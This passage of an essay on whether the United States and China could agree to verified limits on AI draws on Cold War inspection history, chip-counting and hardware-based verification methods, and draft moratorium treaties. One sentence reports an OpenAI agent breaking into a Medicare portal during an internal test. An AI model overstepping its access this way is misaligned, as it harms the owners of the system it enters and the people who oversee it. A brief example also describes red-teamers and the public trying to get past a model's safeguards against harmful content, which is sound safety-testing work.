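By then it was some Americans who were nervous about inspections. In March 1987 the Reagan administration proposed stationing about 200 Soviet inspectors at six to 14 American missile facilities, according to the Los Angeles Times (1987). The arms control analyst Michael Krepon wondered whether the benefits would outweigh the risk of espionage. The National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019) notes that most of the proposals for still more intrusive inspections that year came from the Soviet side. In August Washington withdrew its own demand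 to inspect any suspicious site. Officials said a worldwide ban would be easier to police, but American agencies and companies had also disliked the idea of having Soviet inspectors on their premises.

### What changed in Moscow

Culture, leadership and material position each explain part of this reversal.

| Explanation | What it accounts for | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Culture | Decades of refusal, and resistance from the KGB and the military | Why officials raised in that culture gave way so quickly |
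| Leadership | The timing | Why the new leader wanted an agreement |
| Material position | The motive: a costly arms race and a nuclear war that nobody could win | Why earlier leaders with similar problems kept refusing |

Hotta (2021), in *Resurgence of the Stockholm Conference*, credits the Stockholm decision mostly to Gorbachev, his inexperienced foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze and the chief negotiator in Stockholm, who overcame opposition from the KGB and the armed forces. Hotta also rejects the idea that the Chernobyl nuclear accident of April 1986 was decisive. Chernobyl is therefore weak evidence that a frightening AI accident would open China's data centres to inspection.

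The three men had earlier work to build on. Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, trace the change in military thinking to studies the Soviet General Staff carried out in 1968 and 1972. Official plans for a war in Europe called for troops to advance 150 kilometres a day. The studies found that on a nuclear battlefield they would advance less than 50, and that radiation would kill most of them. Under Communist doctrine the Soviet side had to win, so the planners kept their doubts to themselves and went on writing plans that ended in victory.

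In 1985 the chief of the Soviet General Staff, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, was secretly preparing a programme to abolish nuclear weapons. It would also have preserved the Soviet advantage in tanks and troops, so his motives were mixed. But the episode fits Johnston's view that one country can contain more than one strategic culture, since the programme reflected a different culture from the one outsiders saw in Soviet speeches.

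Gorbachev had material reasons to listen. He believed that the arms race was ruining the Soviet economy, and he described the American Pershing II missiles in Europe as "a gun pressed to our temple". But the economy had been in trouble for years, and the two nuclear arsenals had been roughly equal since about 1970, which left plenty of time for parity to produce the confidence that Shearer hoped for. Moscow still kept refusing inspections of its forces under Leonid Brezhnev and his two ailing successors.

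Most likely, material pressure gave Moscow a reason to change and Gorbachev decided when. Culture made the change harder but did not prevent it. By Gray's standard, if three men could overturn a rule in a year and a half, the rule was either not deeply cultural or not beyond a leader's control.

Russia barred American inspectors from its nuclear bases in August 2022, after relations collapsed over its invasion of Ukraine. A defender of the cultural explanation might see this as a return to the old habit. But Russia had admitted inspectors for most of the preceding three decades, and the refusal followed a sharp change in its circumstances. We can't know what would have happened in the 1980s under a different leader, so the case can't settle the matter alone.

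### China's nuclear secrecy

China has never said how many nuclear warheads it has. The US Defense Department put the number in the low 200s in 2020 and above 600 by mid-2024. In 2021 independent researchers used commercial satellite images to find large fields of new, unannounced missile silos in the Chinese desert.

Chinese officials defend this secrecy as protection for the weaker side. If Washington knew exactly how many missiles China had and where they were, it could plan to destroy them all in a first strike. A state with thousands of warheads can reveal more because some would survive anyway. Beijing argues that intentions matter more than numbers and points to its promise since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first. In 2020 it refused to join arms talks with the United States and Russia, and a senior diplomat said China would be happy to take part once the Americans reduced their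 arsenal to China's level.

China's behaviour elsewhere suggests that it will accept some inspections. It has received hundreds under the Chemical Weapons Convention and opens some civilian nuclear plants to the International Atomic Energy Agency. In 1997 it agreed with Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan to limit forces within 100 kilometres of their shared borders and to let one another check compliance. This is not the pattern one would expect from a general culture of secrecy. China has been more willing to let outsiders in when the same rules bound its partners and the visits did not expose its nuclear deterrent.

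Changes of leader in China have not had the effect that Gorbachev's rise had in Moscow. China has kept its warhead numbers secret under Mao Zedong and every leader since, including some who opened the economy to the world. But none of them faced Gorbachev's combination of economic strain and military parity, so the comparison is weak.

If weakness explains the secrecy, China should become more open as its arsenal grows, but so far it has not. In July 2024 it suspended arms control talks with the United States in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan, though that September it did take the small step of notifying Washington before test-firing a long-range missile into the Pacific. The United States still has around 3,700 warheads in its military stockpile, so Chinese leaders may not yet feel secure enough to reveal more. Or they may have become used to secrecy and would keep it even at parity.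 Only a much larger Chinese arsenal would show which explanation is right, and the Soviet precedent suggests that openness could come fifteen years or more after parity.

### Shaping a proposal for AI

China is probably secretive about AI partly because it is behind. Hiding its data centres makes them harder to sabotage, and hiding its chip supply makes it harder for Washington to cut off. China would have less reason to hide either if an agreement protected its data centres from attack and gave it reliable access to some chips. The ruling party also wants to control information at home, and that motive looks more durable. Inspectors who interviewed Chinese engineers freely, or examined the systems that censor the internet, would threaten that control under almost any leader the party might choose.

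In the United States, the two-thirds Senate vote needed to approve a treaty is a lasting obstacle because it is written into the Constitution. The pursuit of primacy depends more on circumstances. Insisting on dominance is easier while ahead, and an American government that lost its lead might see more merit in a limit that also bound China.

Washington may also be less willing to admit inspectors than it expects. In 1987 Richard Perle, an assistant defence secretary, said that the United States had more to learn from inspections because its society was so open. But in AI, the leading American companies keep their best models secret, while several Chinese companies let anyone download theirs. China might therefore learn more than the United States from inspections that looked inside the models.

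Negotiators could borrow some ideas from the Soviet agreements for working around these attitudes. The annual limit on inspections let Moscow tell its generals how much intrusion to expect. The inspectors at Votkinsk had the narrow task of finding out whether a banned missile was leaving the factory. Inspectors at a data centre could have a similarly narrow task, such as checking whether anyone was training a system above an agreed ceiling. How they might do that without learning too much else is a technical problem. Governments could begin with civilian sites, as the Soviet Union first accepted inspection in places that mattered little to its security.

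The United States and China could inspect each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under the INF Treaty, instead of creating a powerful world agency. That would suit American distrust of global bodies and give China the equal standing it wants. China prefers to write global rules through the United Nations, but it might be satisfied if the two countries reported their results there.

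Before 1985, no wording would have persuaded Moscow to accept inspections, and the same may be true of Washington or Beijing now. Xi Jinping has led China since 2012 and has no obvious successor, while Trump's term runs until January 2029. AI might become dangerous before either country has a leader who wants inspections, but diplomats can still prepare for such a leader. NATO countries presented their inspection proposals in Stockholm in January 1984, more than a year before Gorbachev took office, so his negotiators had a detailed text to bargain over as soon as he let them.

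## Can compliance be checked without revealing too much?

Once a government agrees to admit inspectors, it has to decide what they may see. Too little access could let a rival train forbidden AI systems undetected, while too much could expose model designs, military secrets and the locations of potential bombing targets. The argument's fifth premise is that states can check compliance without giving up more than they can accept, and much of what they would give up is secrecy.

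### Why a stag hunt still needs inspectors

Inspectors may be needed even in a stag hunt, where neither state wants to cheat as long as the other holds back. A government that doubts the danger can promise to pause as easily as one that fears it, so a state can't tell from the promise which kind of rival it faces.

With the payoffs from the LessWrong example and a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a state should pause only if it is at least 63 percent sure that its rival will too. A state that starts out 50 percent sure therefore plans to race. If inspectors would catch a secret violation 80 percent of the time and never raise a false alarm, a clean report would raise the state's confidence to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 83 percent. It should now pause, although neither state's preferences have changed.

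Inspectors have a harder job in a prisoner's dilemma because the rival wants to cheat. They have to detect cheating early enough that it isn't worthwhile.

### How long progress can stay hidden

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two AI companies that can change their speed of development at any moment, from a standstill to full speed. A safety threshold, which represents safety research and the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed slower than the companies' full speed. There is no danger while both companies' capabilities are at or below the threshold, but once either company exceeds it, a disaster could permanently end both companies' profits. Until a disaster happens, each company's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's.

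The companies can race at full speed or "pace", advancing no faster than safety does. The outcome depends on where the risk of disaster above the threshold falls relative to two cutoffs. In the formulas, g is the speed at which safety advances as a share of full speed, α is how strongly a company's own progress raises its profits, and β is how strongly its rival's progress lowers them.

- If the risk is below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies can't sustain pacing, and racing is stable.
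- If the risk is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both stable.
- If the risk is above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and unrestrained racing isn't.

Suppose that safety advances at half of full speed, and that a year of racing raises a company's own profits by about 49 percent (α = 0.4) and lowers its rival's by about 18 percent (β = 0.2). Suppose also that the risk is the same everywhere above the threshold. If both companies race instead of pacing, each gains ten percentage points of growth a year, which isn't worth a risk of more than 10 percent a year. A company that slows down alone gives up 20 points, so doing so is justified only if the risk is above 20 percent a year.

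Faster safety research makes restraint easier. If safety advanced at 80 percent of full speed, the cutoffs would fall to 4 and 8 percent. Starting early also helps, because a leader that is far above the threshold may prefer to keep racing rather than wait for safety to catch up.

So far, each company can see the other's progress at once. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a company's new capabilities stay hidden for a fixed time, until it releases them. A company that secretly races during that time builds a lead that its rival can't erase by racing later. With the numbers above, and profits a year away counting for about a quarter less than profits now, their formulas give these limits:

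| Yearly risk of disaster above the threshold | Longest delay at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| Below 10 percent | Pacing can't last even without a delay |
| 11 percent | About 6 months |
| 12 percent | About 13 months |
| 15 percent | About 3 years |
| 20 percent or more | Any delay |

Getting information quickly therefore matters most when the danger is barely large enough to justify restraint. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the delay by letting an outside evaluator, such as the research organisation METR, follow their internal work.

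The players in this model are companies that maximise profits, and a footnote says only that the results "might also apply to US-China AI competition". States might find restraint easier in one respect. In a purely military race, each side's progress hurts the other almost as much as it helps itself, so neither gains much if both race. In the model, this means that α and β are nearly equal and the lower cutoff is close to zero.

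The model also treats a hidden AI system as harmless until its release. But the OpenAI agent that broke into the Medicare portal was part of an internal test, so real systems can do damage before the public or a foreign government knows they exist.

### What else inspectors learn

States would save a great deal of money if they agreed not to arm, but they rarely do. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states often refuse because an inspection thorough enough to catch cheating would also make the inspected state easier to attack. The usual explanation is that each state fears the other will cheat in secret, which they find incomplete because a state can prove that it isn't cheating by letting its rival inspect.

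Their basic model has one state that could arm in secret and another that monitors it, though Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that the main results hold when both can arm. Monitoring has to be good enough to deter cheating. If we ignore their discount on future gains, a state will keep its word when

(s + d(1 − s)) × V ≥ s × G − k

Here s is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and d is the chance that monitors notice an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. V is the most the deal can offer the state for complying, G is what the state would gain from the new weapons, and k is the cost of trying to build them.

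A technology that allows a faster breakout needs closer inspection. Suppose V is 10, G is 60 and k is 1. If secret arming has a 10 percent chance of success in each period, monitors must be able to notice at least 44 percent of attempts. If the chance is 15 percent, they must be able to notice at least 76 percent.

Monitoring also must not reveal so much that the inspecting state would do better to break the deal and attack. Suppose attacking becomes the better choice once inspectors see enough to detect 60 percent of attempts to cheat. In the slower case, the two states could agree on any level of inspection between 44 and 60 percent, but in the faster case no level would satisfy both. If inspection revealed only cheating, inspectors could watch everything, and the states could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

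Coe and Vaynman's most dramatic example is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but went on obstructing UN inspectors. Drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, they attribute this to Saddam Hussein's fear of being overthrown. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. The office responsible for hiding Iraq's weapons also handled Saddam's personal security, so anyone who investigated it could learn how to reach him. American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

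Coe and Vaynman believe that the war would not have happened without this trade-off. That is hard to know, because Iraq readmitted inspectors in late 2002 and the United States invaded anyway. Better inspections might not have satisfied a government that also wanted to remove Saddam.

The great powers faced a similar problem between the world wars, when they limited battleships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could count them. But a factory that made airliners could quickly switch to bombers, and only inspectors could have checked for that. Britain opposed inspections because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. It feared that if France saw what one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard", France would stop relying on British protection.

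The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but signed SALT I in 1972, without requiring inspectors. Coe and Vaynman attribute the later success to better spy satellites. They also explain that a sensor at the missile factory helped make the INF Treaty acceptable, because it could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

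The three rivalries account for about 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. But Coe and Vaynman chose them partly for their variety, so they are good evidence that this trade-off can block agreements and weaker evidence of how often it does.

### Telling military from civilian use

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) gives another reason for the success of SALT I. In the early 1960s, Soviet missiles and space rockets shared boosters and launch sites, so American analysts struggled to tell them apart. By the early 1970s, missiles sat in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still took off from well-known sites. Better satellites would have helped much less if the two had continued to look alike. The same limitation applies to AI, because a clear photograph of a data centre doesn't reveal what its chips are doing.

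Vaynman and Volpe sorted 24 military technologies by how easy it is to tell military from civilian use and by how widely states use them. A widely used technology is riskier to inspect because inspectors will come across more unrelated secrets.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use is easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles since 1970: treaties with few obstacles | Warships and aircraft: treaties with limited inspections or none |
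| **Military use is hard to recognise** | Nuclear technology: treaties with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones and modern satellites: almost no treaties |

They call the combination of many uses and unclear purposes the "dead zone". Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons ran into this problem in the late 1970s. The Soviet Union wanted a ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, since a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. The Americans insisted that the shuttle was not a weapon but struggled to find a way to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the inspections needed for a ban could reveal too much about American forces and civilian space technology.

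Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone too. Military and civilian systems will probably look the same unless inspectors can examine their inner workings. Few governments would allow such inspections, because both armies and companies will use AI for so many purposes. AI was not one of the 24 technologies, so this is a forecast based on other cases.

The forecast also concerns controls on military AI, whereas a ceiling on the largest training runs would apply to every system, so inspectors would not have to tell military models from civilian ones. Coe and Vaynman describe a similar option from the interwar period, when the great powers could have banned all motor vehicles, civilian as well as military. Such a ban would have been easier to check but very expensive for their economies. A ceiling on AI training would likewise require states to give up some peaceful benefits in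 return for easier checking. Inspections could still expose sensitive information, since one data centre may serve hospitals, banks and the army.

For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating what states do rather than what they possess. They acknowledge that a state could then respond only after the damage was done. A late response might be tolerable for cyberattacks, but it would be useless against an AI system that nobody could stop.

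### Germs and bombs

Biotechnology is the only technology in the dead zone that states have limited by treaty. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but has no inspectors. Checking compliance would be difficult, because the equipment that grows microbes for vaccines can also grow them for weapons, and a small laboratory can hold enough microbes to start a production line.

In 1979, while the Soviet Union was secretly violating the Biological Weapons Convention, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected the truth, but the treaty gave it no right to visit the site. It could have complained to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the military's responsibility in 1992.

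In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The US Senate did not approve the treaty for years, partly because Americans doubted that they could measure Soviet explosions accurately from abroad. The strength of the seismic waves depends on the local rock as well as the size of the bomb, so the same reading could come from a legal test or a violation.

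In 1988 the American and Soviet governments tried out their methods in the Joint Verification Experiment. Soviet scientists brought instruments to an American test in Nevada that August, and American scientists went to a Soviet test in Kazakhstan in September. The Americans preferred to lower a cable into a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and the speed of the shock wave showed how large the explosion was. The Soviet side preferred seismic measurements. In 1990 the two governments agreed on detailed rules that used both methods, and the treaty finally came into force.

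The experiment worked partly because each side wanted to learn only one number, the size of an explosion, and could measure it without examining the bomb. It also took place before the governments had agreed on the final rules, so they could find problems without accusing each other of cheating. American and Chinese engineers could similarly test a monitoring device together at one data centre in each country, long before either government accepted a ceiling. They would not learn how to find hidden data centres from such a trial, just as the 1988 experiment measured only tests that each side had announced.

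### Four ways to check limits on AI

According to Baker and colleagues, verifying limits on AI means checking that known chips are doing what their owner claims and that the owner has no large stock of secret ones. The six methods they examine are security features inside chips, devices that intercept data travelling between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and spying. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) covers many of the same methods and adds physical inspections.

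The table below compares the main options. The judgements in its last column are based on assessments from 2024 and 2025, and engineers may have made progress since.

| Method | What it shows | What it exposes | Is it ready? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | How many AI chips a state has and where they are | The size and location of its data centres | Yes for counts on site, but remote checks need more secure chips |
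| Data-centre inspection | Whether known chips could be training a forbidden system | Possibly models, data and code | Yes for visits and cameras, but mostly not for confidential checks of what chips are doing |
| Hardware that reports its own use | What each chip has been doing | Little if it is secure, but possibly everything if it has a hidden flaw | Not against a determined government |
| Staff interviews | Violations that employees know about | Whatever else they know | Yes, but nobody knows how well they would work |

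**Counting AI chips** is the closest equivalent to counting battleships. Few factories can make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could follow the chips from the factory to the data centre, count them and install cameras to check that they stay there. Scher and Thiergart think this is more reliable than searching for secret data centres, partly because developers can increasingly spread one training run across several sites.

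Chips could also report their location. A server sends a chip a message and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within ten milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. This would reveal only the chip's rough position and would not require a visit. However, anyone who extracted the secret key that identifies the chip could fake its location.

A government that fears an attack may consider even a count of its chips too revealing, because it amounts to a target list. The count also doesn't show whether the chips are being used to train a new system or to answer customers' questions.

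**Inspection of data centres** could use records of a centre's work to check that it had too little unexplained computing time to break the rules. For example, 10,000 chips provide 900,000 chip-days in 90 days. If inspectors confirm how 860,000 of them were used, 40,000 remain unexplained. That is too few for a forbidden training run that needs 300,000, but ten such data centres could do it together. Better algorithms would also reduce the computing power needed. If it halved each year, the same run would take only 37,500 chip-days after three years, and one data centre could do it alone.

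Inspectors could check the records by rerunning samples of the declared work and seeing whether the results match. They would need a computing centre that both governments trusted not to leak the developer's model, code and data, which would be difficult to build.

Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about a method that wouldn't require inspectors to see any code. Engineers could connect a group of, say, 128 chips with fast links but allow only a slow connection to the outside. The group could still answer users' questions, which takes little data, but it couldn't exchange data with other groups fast enough to train a large model efficiently. They think this would need only minor changes to existing technology, along with physical access to check that nobody had added faster cables.

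**Hardware that reports its own use** could in theory reveal the most about compliance and the least about anything else. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a second processor attached to each AI chip inside a tamper-resistant case. This processor could confirm, without revealing the model, that the chip had followed agreed rules. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

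Rival governments would have to trust the processor's designers. Aarne and Petrie note that people have long suspected the US National Security Agency of planting weaknesses in American encryption standards. China might suspect the same of an American monitoring device, and the United States would be equally wary of a Chinese one. The two countries could design the processor together and publish the plans, or each could supply its own and have the chip lock itself if the two processors gave different results.

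They would also have to watch the factories. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking apart a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000. If someone slipped 1,000 altered devices into production, the sample would have about a 63 percent chance of including at least one. With 100 altered devices, the chance would be about 10 percent. Secretly training a frontier system would require many altered devices, but stealing a finished model might require only one.

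**Staff interviews and whistleblower programmes** need no new technology. Large AI projects employ many people, any of whom might reveal a violation. Baker and colleagues warn that the results depend on how many employees know about the violation, how loyal they are and how well they lie. A government could keep a secret project small or threaten its employees' families. Interviews could also reveal much more than violations, because an engineer who knows about a forbidden training run probably also knows how the company's best model works.

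Several imperfect methods could work well together. If four methods each had a 50 percent chance of catching a violation and worked independently, all four would miss it only about 6 percent of the time. But each additional method would expose new information, so states can't keep adding them indefinitely. An international inspectorate could limit the exposure by telling governments only whether a state had complied. It would have to keep out foreign spies, which the UN inspectors in Iraq failed to do.

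### When inspection is worth its price

An agreement is worthwhile for a state if the danger it avoids outweighs both the secrets it exposes and the cheating that could go unnoticed, so neither verification nor secrecy has to be perfect.

The LessWrong payoffs can show what this means. When the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent, a state expects to lose 18 if both sides race and 26 if it pauses while its rival secretly builds superintelligence. When the risk is 5 percent, it expects to lose 4.5 and 14. Suppose that it can choose between two inspection systems:

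| Inspection system | Cost of exposed secrets | Chance of undetected cheating | Total cost at 20 percent risk | Total cost at 5 percent risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 1 | 30 percent | 8.8 | 5.2 |
| Intensive | 6 | 5 percent | 7.3 | 6.7 |

If the risk is 20 percent, either system is much better than racing, which has an expected loss of 18. If the risk is 5 percent, the expected loss from racing is only 4.5, so neither system is worth accepting. A government that fears the risk is high could therefore accept inspectors that a more sceptical government would find too intrusive.

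In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that political uncertainty, such as a change of leader, can lead rivals with an informal understanding to add light monitoring as a precaution, and rivals that expect deception to take a chance on intensive verification. The United States and China look more like rivals that expect deception, which makes the potential harm from revealing sensitive information particularly important.

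Each government has to make this calculation for itself, and two governments that both put the risk at 20 percent could still fail to agree. Suppose one has more to hide, so its loss from secrets exposed by intensive inspection would be 17 instead of 6. Its total loss would be 18.3, slightly worse than racing, so it would accept only light inspection. If the other thought its rival had a 70 percent chance of cheating undetected under light inspection, its own loss would be 19.2, and it would insist on intensive inspection. They would then race even though both preferred a joint pause. A device that checked just as thoroughly but reduced the first government's loss from exposed secrets from 17 to 12 would make a deal possible.

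## Could rivals agree on the terms of a moratorium?

Two governments that have settled how much inspection to allow must also agree on what the inspectors will enforce. The argument's sixth premise is that they can. A moratorium is the hardest case. The parties have to decide where each stops, how long the halt lasts, how it ends and what happens to a state that breaks it. Two states may disagree on these terms even if both would prefer any halt to a race.

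### Bargaining before enforcement

Most research on cooperation between rivals examines how they can keep each other from cheating or gaining an edge. Long before his work on AGI, Fearon argued in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) that states first face the problem of agreeing on terms to enforce. When states care a lot about the future, a deal is easier to enforce, because a cheater has more to lose from retaliation. But each state also gains more from favourable terms that will last, so it bargains harder and may put off an agreement in the hope that its rival will give way.

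The choice of a freeze point for AI illustrates the problem. A freeze today would preserve the American lead, while a freeze that first let China catch up would cost the United States that lead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each freeze has these values per year, compared with racing:

| Freeze point | Value to the United States | Value to China |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop today | 6 | 3 |
| The United States stops today, and China stops once it has caught up | 3 | 6 |
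| No agreement | 0 | 0 |

Both states do better under either freeze than in a race, but each gains 3 more a year from the freeze it prefers. Over a two-year freeze, a state gains 6 by getting its way. A state that holds out for another year loses 3, the value of a year under the freeze it likes less, so holding out makes sense only if its rival has more than a 50 percent chance of giving way in that year. Over a 20-year freeze, a state gains 60 by getting its way, so the chance only has to be above 5 percent.

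Fearon treats such bargaining as a war of attrition, in which delay hurts both sides until one gives in. If each state concedes at the rate that makes waiting and conceding equally good for its rival, they will take on average one year to agree on the two-year freeze and ten years to agree on the 20-year one. Ten years is too long for a government that thinks AI could become catastrophic within that time.

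Fear would speed up an agreement, but only if both states felt it. If the race were dangerous enough to make each freeze worth 9 more a year to both states, the average wait for the 20-year freeze would fall to two and a half years. A frightened state that loses 12 from each year of delay should hold out only if its rival has at least a 20 percent chance of giving way, while a sceptical state that loses 3 needs only a 5 percent chance. The sceptical state can therefore wait longer and will probably get better terms. This gives each government a reason to look calm while it negotiates, even though its rival must see that it is worried before trusting a pause.

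In reality the values would also change during the talks. If China expected to close the gap within a year, it would want to delay a freeze until then, and the United States would also want to delay if it expected its chip controls to widen the gap.

The United States could offer China something worth 1.5 a year in return for stopping today, which would leave each with 4.5. It might, for example, let Chinese companies use American models or buy more chips. Letting China catch up first would be harder to police. Researchers already disagree about the size of the gap, so inspectors would struggle to tell when China had closed it, and American officials would have to trust China to stop at that point.

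### Who gives up what first

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar dispute in 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs. In June, Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or control every dangerous stage of atomic production, from the uranium mine onwards, and inspect the rest. Under his plan, no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had, but only once these controls were working.

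Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and work out the controls afterwards. He also refused to give up the veto.

Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory and abandon its bomb project while the Americans kept their bombs. Gromyko's required the Americans to destroy their bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some. In December 1946 the commission endorsed the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not work without the consent of the Soviet Union, which tested its first bomb in 1949.

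The order of concessions was probably not the only reason the talks failed. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in 1945 to build the bomb and might have rejected any terms. The Americans tested two atomic bombs in the Pacific in July 1946, during the talks.

A moratorium on superintelligence would avoid part of this problem, because neither side has a superintelligence to destroy. But the two governments could easily have the same argument about chips. China might insist that Washington lift its export controls before any inspector enters a Chinese data centre, and Washington might insist on the inspections first. They could divide the exchange into small steps, so that neither side ever conceded much more than the other.

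### A draft treaty

The most detailed proposal for a moratorium is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe, published it in November 2025. The proposal's limits depend on how many arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, and MIRI's *Summary* of the treaty gives the same limits.

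| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve, and developers may use only listed methods |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| More than 10²³ on a model that existed before the treaty | Banned |

These limits are far below the frontier. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations, and about 30 with more than 10²⁵. People could keep using those models, but developers could not train better ones.

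MIRI's proposed treaty would enforce the limits mainly by controlling chips. Within 120 days, each state would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into declared, monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s together cost about $500,000 in 2025. They could perform 10²² operations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. Monitors would also track new chips, and the treaty's executive council could cap production to prevent stockpiling.

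The treaty also restricts research, because MIRI's researchers estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, 16 chips would be able to train in a week a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁴ operations to train now. States would control or ban research into more efficient training of general-purpose AI, better AI chips and ways to spread training across many sites. Scientists could still develop narrow systems for tasks such as medical diagnosis. It would be hard to separate permitted research from restricted research, because a method that reduces the computing power needed to train medical models might do the same for chatbots.

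A state accused of a violation would have five days to explain itself. The council could order an inspection at 24 hours' notice, up to 20 times a year in any one country. If diplomacy and sanctions failed, the other parties could use cyberattacks or military force against the violator's AI facilities, and all parties would have promised in advance not to retaliate for such an attack.

Under this procedure, either of the council's two initial members, the United States and China, could block an inspection of its own territory or a finding that it had cheated. The other could still act on evidence from its spies, but it would have to choose between sanctions and force without any neutral judgement. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, proposes a 15-member council that could order inspections by majority vote.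 That would remove the veto, as Baruch wanted, but neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to give other countries the power to inspect its data centres against its will.

MIRI's researchers concede that their treaty gives up the American lead. But the United States would keep its better existing models, and China couldn't train new ones to match them, so in the short run the treaty would resemble a freeze at today's capabilities. The treaty also offers China something in return, since parties could normally buy AI chips from one another, which would end most American controls on selling chips to China. Sales of chipmaking machines would still need the council's unanimous approval, so Washington could block them. Both governments might think they were giving up too much, and MIRI's researchers say that the political will for such a treaty doesn't yet exist.

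### How a halt would end

MIRI's treaty has no end date. Its researchers suggest that governments could lift the limits once scientists had a track record of several years in making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They also want strong controls on misuse and an internationally monitored project to develop AI cautiously. A state could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to disable or hand over its large chip clusters and chip-making machines. Other states could still attack it if it later tried to build superintelligence. Fearon's reasoning implies that both governments would bargain hard over terms that are so difficult to escape.

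In a July 2026 paper, Finke looks for an agreement that states could leave more easily. He thinks the purpose of a limit on AI should be to gain time to prepare for rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval, and that governments should raise the limit in steps as they become better prepared. Past treaties offer little guidance on when to do this. None of those he surveyed specifies conditions for ending the whole treaty, and most only explain how an unhappy party may leave. He considers several conditions for relaxing a limit.

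| Condition | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed date arrives | Nobody can dispute it | Developers can get ready to race on that date, whether or not AI is safer |
| AI causes few harmful incidents | Officials can count incidents | Someone could cause incidents to prolong the limit, and safe weak systems don't prove that strong ones will be safe |
| Experts judge that AI is safe enough | It addresses the danger itself | Governments may disagree with the experts |
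| A joint global AI project exists | It is easy to confirm | If the condition names a particular state, that state can prolong the limit by refusing to join |

Safety tests can be misleading, even though they may seem to offer a more objective condition, as one of Finke's examples shows. Developers built a system to resist attempts to make it produce harmful content. Testers spent 3,000 hours trying, and none got past its defences on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days.

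Finke therefore recommends that governments start with a five-year limit and create an organisation to propose the conditions for relaxing it. If the parties haven't agreed on the conditions after five years, they could extend the limit by two years or let it lapse. A state could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about that long, so the parties would have time to respond if an outsider began to catch up.

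A five-year term makes the first negotiation easier but postpones part of the dispute until the fifth year. A state that expected to win a new race could then reject every proposed condition and wait for the limit to lapse. Under MIRI's treaty, by contrast, the limits stay until both governments agree to lift them, so a state that benefited from the halt could refuse forever.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, one of the agreements in Finke's survey, suggests that a state may accept a lower rank for a while. It limited Japan's battleship fleet to three-fifths the size of the American or British one. Japan signed, but many of its naval officers resented the ratio, and in 1934 the government gave the required two years' notice that it would leave. An unequal freeze on AI might similarly last until the weaker side thought it could do better without it.

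### Breaking out

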